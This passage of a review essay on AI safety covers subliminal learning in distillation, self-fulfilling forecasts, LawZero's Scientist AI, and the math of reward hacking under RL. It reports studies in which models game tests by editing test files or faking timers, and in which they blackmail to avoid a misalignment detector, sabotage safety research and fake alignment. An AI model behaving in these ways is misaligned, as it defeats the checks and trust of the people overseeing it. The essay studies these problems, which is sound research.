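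Students trained on these correct answers picked up their teacher's tendency to accept or avoid harm. Students based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided the harmful option 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the other teacher, a gap almost as wide as the one between the teachers themselves. For students based on Granite-4.1-8B, the gap was 23 percentage points. With a second pair of teachers, based on a different model, the effect was weaker, and Granite students behaved almost the same whichever teacher they learned from.

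Part of the signal was in the roughly 2% of the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones. When Tang and Yen left that text out of the training, the gap for Granite students shrank from 23 points to 9.5, and for Qwen students from 28 to 20. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the effect. Nor did later training towards safer choices, although that training made students more cautious overall.

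Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on how often students complied with harmful requests. But the teachers themselves barely differed in this, so such compliance could still pass from teacher to student. A more important limitation is that the teachers got their attitudes from fine-tuning on chosen scenarios. The findings therefore leave open whether a habit of exploiting tests, learned through RL, would spread through unrelated answers in the same way.

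The experiment extends earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from training data unrelated to that trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that is told to love cats and then continues sequences of numbers. A student trained on those sequences can come to prefer cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this works mainly when teacher and student started as the same model. Developers create that situation when they distil an RL-trained model back into the model it started from, a practice that *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* describes.

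Unsafe behaviour can also spread this way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that students trained on filtered records of an agent's work still picked up its unsafe tendencies. The choices in those records were milder than an ordinary model's, so a student that copied only these choices should have become more cautious.

Students don't need to read anything the teacher wrote. In one variant, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores how likely it would have been to write each word itself. Tang and Yen still found gaps of 7 and 9 points, and *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment spreads under this method too.

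Distillation doesn't copy everything, however. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that a programming model trained on the work of Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted its teacher's full range of actions but used them in a less varied way. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) warns that a student can perform well and still differ from its teacher in other respects, such as social bias. A developer therefore can't assume that a student will be safe because its teacher is safe, or because a bad teacher's answers were filtered.

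This complicates the policy that Cohen and Hutter recommend. They want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and go easier on imitators, so that concern about burdening the safer systems doesn't delay rules for the dangerous ones. A distilled model could count as an imitator under such a rule, because it never received a reward itself. To apply the rule sensibly, regulators would have to know whose behaviour the model learned to imitate and how that demonstrator was trained.

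## Is a system that only predicts safe?

An imitator does what some person would do, so it can inherit that person's faults. An imitator of a reckless banker would make the same bad loans. A forecaster predicts what will happen, so it would instead estimate the chance that the bank fails. It doesn't need to share anyone's aims to do this, and it outputs only a number.

Even a system that only predicts can affect the world through its predictions. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the announcement. Whether a forecaster learns to use this influence to make its predictions come true depends on how its developers score it.

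### Rewarding honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. With the logarithmic rule, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance loses 0.11 nats if it rains and 2.30 nats if it doesn't.

Suppose the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster reports p. Then

expected loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

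The slope of this curve is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest when p = q. If the true chance is 30%, the expected loss is 0.61 nats for an honest report and 0.76 for a report of 10%. Scoring rules are called strictly proper when only the honest report minimizes expected loss. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text.

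The calculation holds q fixed while p varies, so it assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The assumption is safe for forecasts of rain, but a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure.

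### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose depositors stay calm if the published chance of a bank run is below 20%, and the real chance is then 5%. If the published chance is 20% or more, many people withdraw their money, and the real chance is 50%. Forecasts of 5% and 50% are both self-consistent, meaning that each is accurate once published.

The expected loss is 0.20 nats for the 5% forecast and 0.69 for the 50% forecast, because a run with a 5% chance of happening is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. A forecaster that understood the effects of its forecasts and chose them for their expected score would therefore announce 5%.

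That would be good for depositors, but only by luck, because the expected loss is the same at 95% as at 5%. If the two self-consistent forecasts were 50% and 95%, the same forecaster would announce 95% and make the run almost certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a run changes smoothly with the forecast p:

chance of a run = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

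Here the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, 10% and 90% tie with an expected loss of 0.33 nats. But a slightly dishonest forecast scores best. Announcing about 97% makes the real chance about 94% and lowers the expected loss to 0.25 nats. A forecaster that optimized its score would therefore exaggerate the danger and probably cause the run.

Other scoring formulas have this problem too. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the event's probability once the forecast is made. For events with two outcomes, scoring rules can be designed to make the mismatch arbitrarily small, but the stakes then become enormously higher for some probabilities than for others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the mismatch arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative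 Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no predictions.

### How the training loop creates the incentive

These results describe a forecaster that chooses forecasts for their effects. Training on past data doesn't reward that. If 50 of 1,000 banks in the records suffered runs, the model's predictions can't change that number. The same is true of text, because the next word is already written when the model predicts it.

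Suppose engineers publish the model's forecasts, score them against what happens, and use the score as a reward in RL. Forecasts that made events more predictable earn more reward, so training leads the model to make more of them, even if nobody intended that. Selection can have the same effect. If engineers try 20 versions of the model, each in a different city, and keep the one with the smallest error, they may keep the one that did most to make its city predictable.

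Publishing forecasts doesn't by itself create the incentive. Engineers could also refit the model to each new set of outcomes as if its forecasts had not affected them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, methods like this lead to self-consistent forecasts without choosing among them by score. In their bank example, the model's forecast would drift to 10% if it started below 60% and to 90% if it started above.

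This supports part of the pressure hypothesis. Whether a network with a given scoring rule is under pressure to steer events depends on how engineers use the outcomes. But removing that pressure doesn't make a forecast harmless. A model that ends up forecasting 90% will probably still cause a run, even though nothing rewarded it for doing so.

Training a network to predict text doesn't settle what the network has learned. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several things a text predictor might be, including an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run. Such an agent might make bad predictions now to make later ones easier. They think a predictor that simply makes each prediction as accurate as possible is easier to get than other kinds of well-behaved system, because its objective is simple.

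### Asking for an author who is too able

Even a predictor of that kind can give dangerous answers. Hubinger and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about the world. A good predictor infers what sort of world would contain the prompt, then predicts what text would come next in that world. If the prompt is the title page of a brilliant research paper, the predictor has to estimate who would have written it.

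Suppose the model believes that AI systems write 10% of research papers. It also believes that 10% of human papers and 30% of AI papers reach a certain standard. If the prompt implies a paper of that standard, the chance that an AI wrote it is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

Now suppose the user asks for a much better paper, of a quality that only one in 1,000 human papers reaches, but one in 5 AI papers. The chance that the author is an AI rises to 96%. If the model predicts that the most capable AI systems will be malign, the most accurate continuation may be a paper that a malign AI would write, perhaps with a flaw hidden in its safety advice, and the user may not realize this has happened.

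The model is the same for both requests and has no goals, but asking for a rarer kind of text is itself a form of optimization pressure. Restricting a model to a set of texts that it would produce with probability ε moves its output −ln ε nats from normal, which is 2.1 nats for the first request and 3.9 for the second. Ability matters too, because a weak model couldn't reproduce what a superhuman author would write, but it could still be harmful. Hubinger and colleagues say that people shouldn't trust a human-level AI that tries to mimic a malign superintelligence, just as they shouldn't trust a person who tries to.

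Their remedy is to choose prompts that make a human author likely. But a prompt can specify only what appears in the text, not the facts behind it. A malign AI could write "by a careful human researcher" at the top of its paper, and even a web address attached to the text could be fake. They still consider careful prompting the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from a language model.

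### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a predictor called Scientist AI that would estimate what is true instead of what someone would write. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check what other AI systems propose to do.

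Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, launched LawZero in June 2025 to build a system that only predicts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's design in more detail, starting with the training data. Software would rewrite most of the text as records of who said what. Only things like measurements and proofs would be stated as fact. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary text predictor would learn to repeat them. The rewritten data would record only that certain people had made the claim, and the system would have to estimate whether it was true.

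A network called the Predictor would then take a statement and return the probability that it is true. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, would suggest explanations or steps in an argument, and the Predictor would estimate how likely each one was. The Explainer's suggestions could be biased or even misleading, as long as the Predictor assessed them fairly.

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, would decide whether to release an answer. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user asking whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. The scaffold then has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm if the user sees this answer and if nobody does. If releasing the answer would add too much risk, the scaffold withholds it.

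This design could avoid the problem of the dangerous author, because users would ask whether something is true rather than what an expert would write about it. But outside mathematics and science, most training records would be about what people said. Bengio and colleagues assume that the system would learn to judge the truth of such claims from how they fit together, and say that experiments need to test this assumption.

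### Can understanding be separated from acting?

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare their ideal to the laws of physics, which predict that an apple will fall whoever is sitting under the tree. They say that agency requires intelligence, goals and available actions, and that removing any one of these greatly reduces the danger. LawZero wants to increase intelligence and limit goals and available actions. This reasoning is close to the joint hypothesis.

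To keep the Predictor from developing goals, its training would have to be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it could depend on what happens when people use the Predictor's answers. That rules out reinforcement learning on those effects, as well as choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by their errors after release.

The Predictor could still predict the effects of its own forecasts. In the bank example, the scaffold could request the chance of a run if a forecast of 5% were published, and again for 50%. The Predictor would estimate both without any reward for the forecast that is published. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could then pick the self-consistent forecast that is least committal about the future. Here that would presumably be 50%, which is worse for depositors. The later design lets the scaffold pick the safer forecast, using rules that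 people can inspect. Both approaches require the Predictor to be right about the effects of forecasts that nobody publishes, and Fornasiere and colleagues call ensuring this an open problem.

According to the 2025 proposal, a Scientist AI would become both safer and more accurate with more computing power. Its training objective has only one best solution, which is to believe what an ideal reasoner would believe given the same data. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. If this is right, the capability hypothesis is wrong about such systems, at least for dangers that come from the systems' own goals. Even an ideal reasoner can overlook a hazard that its data doesn't reveal.

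A real system would also stop short of the best solution, so Bengio and colleagues offer a bound for imperfect ones:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all possible Predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training favours some over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

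Nobody has measured R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan needed the Predictor to overlook 20 separate dangers, and it had an independent 10% chance of overlooking each, the chance of it overlooking all of them would be 1 in 10²⁰. But neural networks learn general patterns, and a single bad one, such as underestimating a whole class of cyberattacks, could produce all 20 mistakes together. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern for its consequences, though they accept that it could become more common by accident. The bound shows what must be true for the design to be safe, but it is not yet strong evidence that the design would be safe.

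### Putting a predictor in a loop

A predictor with no goals can be the main part of a system that has a goal. A short program could list 1,000 possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to make a company richer, carry out the one with the highest estimate and start again. The program would supply the outcome-directed search, as the programs around the model did in Veedrac's story. A more accurate predictor would make the system better at reaching its goal, whatever that goal was.

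Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the code around a text predictor can easily give it goals. Bengio and colleagues likewise say their safety argument covers only the Predictor, not agents built on top of it or people who deliberately misuse it.

The loop can also bring back the Goodhart effect. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that uses those predictions to pick the action leading to the most happy people. The planner might choose an action that only makes people look happy on camera. Even if every prediction were accurate, choosing actions by how happy people look, a flawed proxy for how happy they are, would cause the harm. Asking a Scientist AI whether people are really happy would be better, but a planner that picks the action with the highest of 1,000 estimates would still favour actions whose benefits the Scientist AI overestimates.

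LawZero would have the Predictor check each action before the system carries it out. This could stop an obviously harmful action, but harm can also build up gradually. If each of 1,000 steps adds an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, each step looks acceptable, but the total chance is 63%. Pursuing a hidden plan is harder for the Predictor because it keeps no memory between questions. For the same reason, it can't recognize somebody else's plan unless the surrounding code shows it the earlier steps. Anyone who obtained a copy of the Predictor could also run it without the checks. Fornasiere and colleagues therefore want to restrict access and block questions about what an agent, such as an expert chemist, would do.

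Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, lists use as an agent among LawZero's longer-term goals for Scientist AI. Such an agent would have one advantage over a model that learned to act through RL, because people could read its goal in the scaffold's code instead of inferring it from the network's behaviour. They would still have to choose a safe goal, and a more accurate Predictor would make a bad choice more dangerous.

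## What does reinforcement learning add to a model that already imitates?

Most of the language models people use are trained with RL as well as by prediction and imitation. If optimization pressure is what makes AI dangerous, most of the danger should come from RL and depend on how far RL moves the model from what it learned by imitation.

### Two ways to adjust the same network

Imitation and RL both work by making some pieces of text more probable. In imitation, a demonstrator supplies the text:

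adjustment ∝ direction that raises ln P(demonstrator's next word)

In RL, the model supplies the text itself. Developers usually train language models with methods called policy gradients, which in their simplest form work like this:

adjustment ∝ (reward − average reward) × direction that raises ln P(model's own answer)

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two pass the tests and score 1 each, and six fail and score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so it makes the passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the failing attempts less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If one of the two passed because it edited the test file, its weight is still 0.75, because the weight depends only on the scores and not on whether a person would have edited the file.

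The name of a training method can hide how the model earns credit, which is what matters. *RL in Name Only?* argues that the usual way of applying RL to language models amounts to supervised learning driven by outcomes. In its experiments on math and number puzzles, repeatedly fine-tuning models on their own right and wrong attempts worked about as well as a standard RL method. A developer could call that supervised fine-tuning, but it would still give a model credit for passing a test by editing the test file.

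### Where training ends up under a KL penalty

Developers can add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents as an explicit control on optimization pressure. Let Q(x) be the starting model's probability of giving answer x, P(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the reward. With a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximize

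average reward − β × KL divergence of P from Q

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the P that does this best. To see where their answer comes from, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from answer y to answer x. The average reward changes in proportion to r(x) − r(y), and the KL divergence changes in proportion to ln(P(x)/Q(x)) − ln(P(y)/Q(y)). At the best P, no such move can help, so

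r(x) − β ln(P(x)/Q(x))

must have the same value for every answer. If that value is c, then P(x) = Q(x) × e^((r(x) − c)/β). Since c is the same for every answer, it only rescales the probabilities, which leaves

P(x) ∝ Q(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. β sets the strength of that evidence, from weak when β is large, so that the model changes only a little, to nearly conclusive when β is small. With no penalty, the best P puts all its probability on whatever earns the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

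The choice of a target distribution is also separate from the method of reaching it. A developer could leave the model's parameters alone and filter its answers until they followed the same distribution. Any exploit would then be exactly as common as after RL, so in the formula the pressure comes from r and β rather than from RL itself.

### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose the tests in the programming example give a bonus of 0.2 for very fast programs, and a program can earn it by faking the timer. The starting model solves the problem honestly with probability 0.30 and earns 1. It fakes the timer with probability 0.001 and earns 1.2. Everything else it does fails and earns 0. At β = 0.1, the relative weights are

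honest solution: 0.30 × e^10 = 6,608

exploit: 0.001 × e^12 = 163

failure: 0.699 × e^0 = 0.7

so the exploit makes up 163 ÷ (6,608 + 163 + 0.7) = 2.4% of the trained model's answers. At β = 0.05 its share is 15%, and at β = 0.02 it is 99%.

All three trained models come from the same starting model and pass the tests more than 99.9% of the time, so they are equally capable if capability is measured by pass rate. But honest solutions make up 98% of the first model's answers, 85% of the second's and 1% of the third's, compared with 30% before training. A moderate amount of RL made the model far more useful, and more RL ruined it, much like the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

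A more capable starting model might find the exploit with probability 0.01 and still solve the problem honestly with probability 0.30. At β = 0.05, the exploit's share would then be 65%, up from 15% with the less capable model.

| Starting probability of the exploit | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.2% | 2% | 88% |
| 0.001 | 2.4% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 65% | 99.9% |

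The pattern is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of exploit over honest solution = starting odds × e^(0.2/β)

If the model finds the exploit ten times as often, the odds go up by a factor of 10. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies them by about 7.4, whatever the starting odds were. The effects of capability and pressure therefore multiply, as the joint hypothesis predicts.

But the starting probability depends on how inclined the model is to cheat as well as how capable it is, so a model that imitates scrupulous programmers very well could start lower than a weaker model that imitates careless ones. Being better at the real task also reduces the exploit's share. If the more capable model solved the problem honestly with probability 0.60 instead of 0.30, the exploit's share at β = 0.05 would be 48% rather than 65%. If it got better only at honest solutions and still found the exploit with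 probability 0.001, the share would fall to 8%.

The exploit takes over in this example because it earns more reward than the honest solution. If faking the timer earned no bonus, both would earn 1, and the exploit's share could never rise above 0.3%, however weak the penalty, because RL under this formula doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded answers. But if the model could barely solve the problem, and the honest solution had a probability of only 0.0001, the exploit would start out ten times as likely and end up as about 90% of the answers at β = 0.05. Training a model on problems that are too hard for it could therefore teach it to cheat, even if cheating earns no more reward than solving them.

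In practice, developers often leave out the penalty and stop training at some point. The length of the run then takes the place of β. An idealized learner might multiply each answer's probability by e^(0.1 × r) at every step and rescale the results. It would match the formula at β = 0.1 after 100 steps, at β = 0.05 after 200, and at β = 0.02 after 500.

A real learner also has to stumble on the exploit before it can strengthen it. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several RL algorithms without a KL term, using eight answers to each of 128 problems per step, or 1,024 answers in total. If each answer had a 0.001 probability of using an exploit, at least one would do so in about 64% of steps. An exploit with a probability of one in a billion would take about a million steps to appear. This raises the question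 of whether RL can lead a model to do something it couldn't do before.

### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models k attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. With one attempt, models that had been through RL on checkable tasks did better than their starting models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them in math, programming and visual reasoning. On one math benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

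Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems in a set of school math questions, and the starting model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly. On a set of competition problems, the starting model could solve nearly everything the RL-trained model could. RL had mostly made good answers more frequent. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did let a model solve new problems, so on this measure imitation added more ability than RL did.

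The KL formula explains why RL raised success on the first attempt, but not why it lowered success over many attempts. Under the formula, if correct answers earn the highest reward, their share of the answers to a given problem should only go up. But all problems share the same parameters, so training on one can change the answers to another. If a problem's correct answers never come up during training, no reward keeps them from becoming less likely. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt success about the same and made success over 128 attempts much lower.

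Other researchers found that RL can expand the range of problems a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed this for tasks the starting model did badly on, such as puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain why the findings differ. In experiments that controlled the models' earlier training data, RL increased what they could solve in 128 attempts only when that data had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the limit of the model's ability. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard math and programming tasks, which text prediction already covers well.

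Later results are also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised first-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) finds that RL mainly helps models finish their answers within the length limit and answer more reliably, and rarely leads them to solve new problems. But in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do, the RL-trained version solved 96.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and missed only one that the starting model did solve. The gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

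Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If the starting model gets each step right 10% of the time, its chance of solving the problem is one in 10²⁰, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If RL raises the chance for each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Byrnes doesn't consider this a genuinely new approach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a similar process, in which RL improves small skills until the model can combine them, and calls the result a new capability.

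The label matters little for safety. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps. Testers who sampled the starting model thousands of times would conclude that it couldn't carry out the attack, but after RL it could. Rewarding only complete attacks wouldn't teach it to do so, because it would never complete one by chance. It would first have to earn rewards for shorter tasks that use the same steps. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that this kind of staged RL took a model to a 100% success rate on a family of artificial problems designed to require new strategies.

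### How much of a model's ability comes from RL?

Even if RL adds abilities, it may add few compared with what the model got from imitation. Byrnes argued this at length in July 2026, comparing RL to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest.

His main argument is about information. When a model learns to predict text, every word gives it feedback. In RL, it may write hundreds of thousands of words and then learn only whether it succeeded, which conveys at most one bit, and less if the result was predictable. A model that succeeds 1% of the time averages about 0.08 bits per attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL offers roughly a millionth as much information as text prediction per unit of computation. Byrnes suggests that if RL used half the computation in a model's training, it might supply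 only 0.01% of the information.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the actual amounts may be very different. Byrnes also measures each kind of training by how much it raises the chance of success at a task. Suppose a random network has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of succeeding, imitation raises that to 0.1%, and RL raises it from there to 90%. Each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, so imitation contributes about 322 bits and RL about 10.

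But ten bits are enough to do a lot of harm. In the worked example, about ten bits took the exploit from 0.1% of answers to 99%. Byrnes's numbers show that RL didn't build the model's knowledge of programming, but RL could still have changed the model's behaviour a lot.

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which he describes as speculative, Beren Millidge asks why RL often produces large gains within as few as ten steps if it conveys so little information. He argues that most of the information in text prediction is irrelevant to the task, whereas almost all of the information in a reward is about success. RL moves the parameters only a short distance, but in a very precise direction, and in a large model a small move can change behaviour a great deal. This also explains why RL works so well on strong models but couldn't teach a model a language from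 nothing. Millidge assumes for the sake of argument that the reward matches exactly what people want. If it doesn't, RL will move the model towards the flaw just as precisely.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the number of bits a model learns is a very poor indicator of danger. Most of what a model learns from text is facts that don't affect its safety, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. Its goals, dispositions and general ways of reasoning matter a great deal for safety and might take very little information to describe. The commenter pointed out that a complete RL training program can fit in 500 lines of code.

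Byrnes largely agreed but argued that imitation supplies goals as well as facts. A model trained on human text will often continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat. Once the model can use tools, the same expectation can become a purposeful action. RL therefore changes goals that the model already has. Neither of them knew how much RL it would take to overwhelm the goals that came from people.

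Byrnes also cites the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Rewards for correct answers don't require this reasoning to be readable, so RL on its own should let it drift towards gibberish. It is still mostly readable, which he takes as evidence that RL hasn't transformed the models. Another commenter objected that a model could develop new ways of thinking and still write in ordinary language, as mathematicians do with new ideas. Byrnes accepted this but said that a total transformation would be visible in the writing, just as someone who went from a first course in number theory to the frontier of research would end up with notes that their younger self couldn't read.

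A third commenter pointed out that companies also wouldn't devote so much of their computing power to RL if it added little of value. Byrnes replied that RL can be a small change overall and still improve exactly the things companies care about. He thinks that if a comparatively small amount of RL is already causing problems, that is a bad sign for a future in which developers use much more.

### Does reward become the model's goal?

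A model that fakes the timer 99% of the time might be pursuing high reward, or it might have a strong habit of faking timers and no goal of getting reward. The formula for P is the same in either case because it describes only how often a model gives each answer.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume a model trained with reinforcement learning seeks reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. For example, a reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would choose the reward over the pizza.

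In policy-gradient training, the reward multiplies the adjustment to the network. The model's edit to the test file can become more likely without the model seeing the number 0.75 or knowing that it exists. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticizes Bostrom for writing that RL typically creates a system that seeks to maximize its reward signal. Turner knew of no case in which RL had produced a system that did this intentionally. He argues that researchers say by convention that RL trains agents to maximize reward, and then mistake the convention for a discovery about what agents want.

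Turner's claim covers policy gradients, not every kind of RL. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner and thought reward was the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A critic of Turner's later essay added that Bostrom had been describing algorithms that learn to estimate future reward, and that some newer systems choose actions by planning towards it. In those newer systems, reward is much closer to being a goal, because they compare possible actions by their predicted reward.

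Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. But a language model has read about rewards and RL before its own RL begins. It may also have read that clever AI systems try to maximize reward, and could come to behave like them. If it reasons about how to get a high reward and then gets one, RL can strengthen that reasoning. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary RL alone to turn a system into a reward optimizer.

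Byrnes replies that whether a system wants reward hardly matters, because a system with no concern for people is ruthless whatever it wants. He also expects that if RL failed to give systems long-term goals, researchers would keep working until it did, because people want AI that can carry out ambitious plans.

This is a good answer for a system that learned everything from rewards, since nothing in its training would have made it care about people. But a language model may already have picked up some concern for people from human text. In the KL formula, RL doesn't change the odds between a kind answer and a callous one that earn the same reward. It makes kind answers less likely only where callous ones earn more, and there it works as it did with the faked timer. How much concern survives would therefore depend on how often the training tasks reward ignoring people's interests. This is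 only a rough guide, because a model that learns to be callous on some tasks may become more callous on others.

In his 2024 essay, Turner mainly argued that text prediction followed by a little RL from human ratings was unlikely to produce a system that schemes against people. A reader asked him about instead training a powerful system on outcomes for an extremely long time, until it learns to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Turner wrote, "You train for agency, you might well get agency." He agreed that this could be a very bad idea and more dangerous than training on text, though he didn't think it would lead to doom by default.

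## With the starting model held fixed, does changing the training change how badly it behaves?

Researchers can test this by making copies of one model, training them differently and comparing how they behave. But the copies may not stay equally capable, because training usually changes what a model can do as well as what it tends to do.

### From cheating on tests to blackmail

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic used RL to train models on programming tasks that left room for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models sabotaged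 safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many others.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, using 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. An honest solution would fail, but a program could pass using tricks such as quitting before the tests ran, and the prompt described these tricks. As a control, they trained other copies of the model on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

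They then put the copies in invented situations. In one, the model learns that its company is about to install a system that can detect misaligned thoughts, and has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. In another, it works for a trading firm that will give it more influence if one more human manager turns out to have broken the rules, so it has a reason to invent a violation. An automated auditor also tried 101 other scenarios. Misbehaviour rose as the copies learned to cheat, which by the end they did almost every time. Copies that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

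Training lasted only 24 steps, which probably changed the model's habits more than its abilities. If so, the result counts against the simple capability hypothesis, which predicts that every copy would be about equally dangerous.

The effect varies in strength. The UK AI Security Institute's attempt to reproduce it, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), used four models from the OLMo 3 and GPT-OSS families. All four learned to cheat under most settings. Most of them then misbehaved more often in the blackmail and trading scenarios than copies trained with the same RL but with the exploits disabled. But even the worst runs in this part of the study misbehaved in only 4.0% to 6.4% of cases on average, and the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, barely changed. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter definition of misbehaviour,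 so these rates may not be comparable with other studies' rates.

### Permission to cheat

Anthropic also reduced the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the exploit was allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still exploited the tests.

Jose and Stastny got the same result with Llama. They added the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training prompt. The copies still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the tests of wider misbehaviour as copies that had never learned to cheat.

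This is hard to explain by optimization pressure alone. The tasks, the rewards and the flaw in the tests were the same with and without the extra line, and RL strengthened the same behaviour in both cases. If strong optimization towards a flawed proxy were enough to cause the wider misbehaviour, permission shouldn't have prevented it.

One explanation is that training also changes what sort of character the model plays. Korbak and colleagues compared RL to updating a belief on evidence, and the same comparison works here. Suppose 1% of the characters a model might play are untrustworthy. Without permission, untrustworthy characters cheat half the time and trustworthy ones 1% of the time. If the model's character cheats once, the chance that it is untrustworthy is

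(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

After two instances of cheating, the chance that the character is untrustworthy rises from 1% to 96%. But if the prompt permits cheating and both trustworthy and untrustworthy characters cheat half the time, the chance stays at 1%. Training that strengthens cheating would therefore strengthen untrustworthy characters only when they are more likely to cheat than trustworthy ones.

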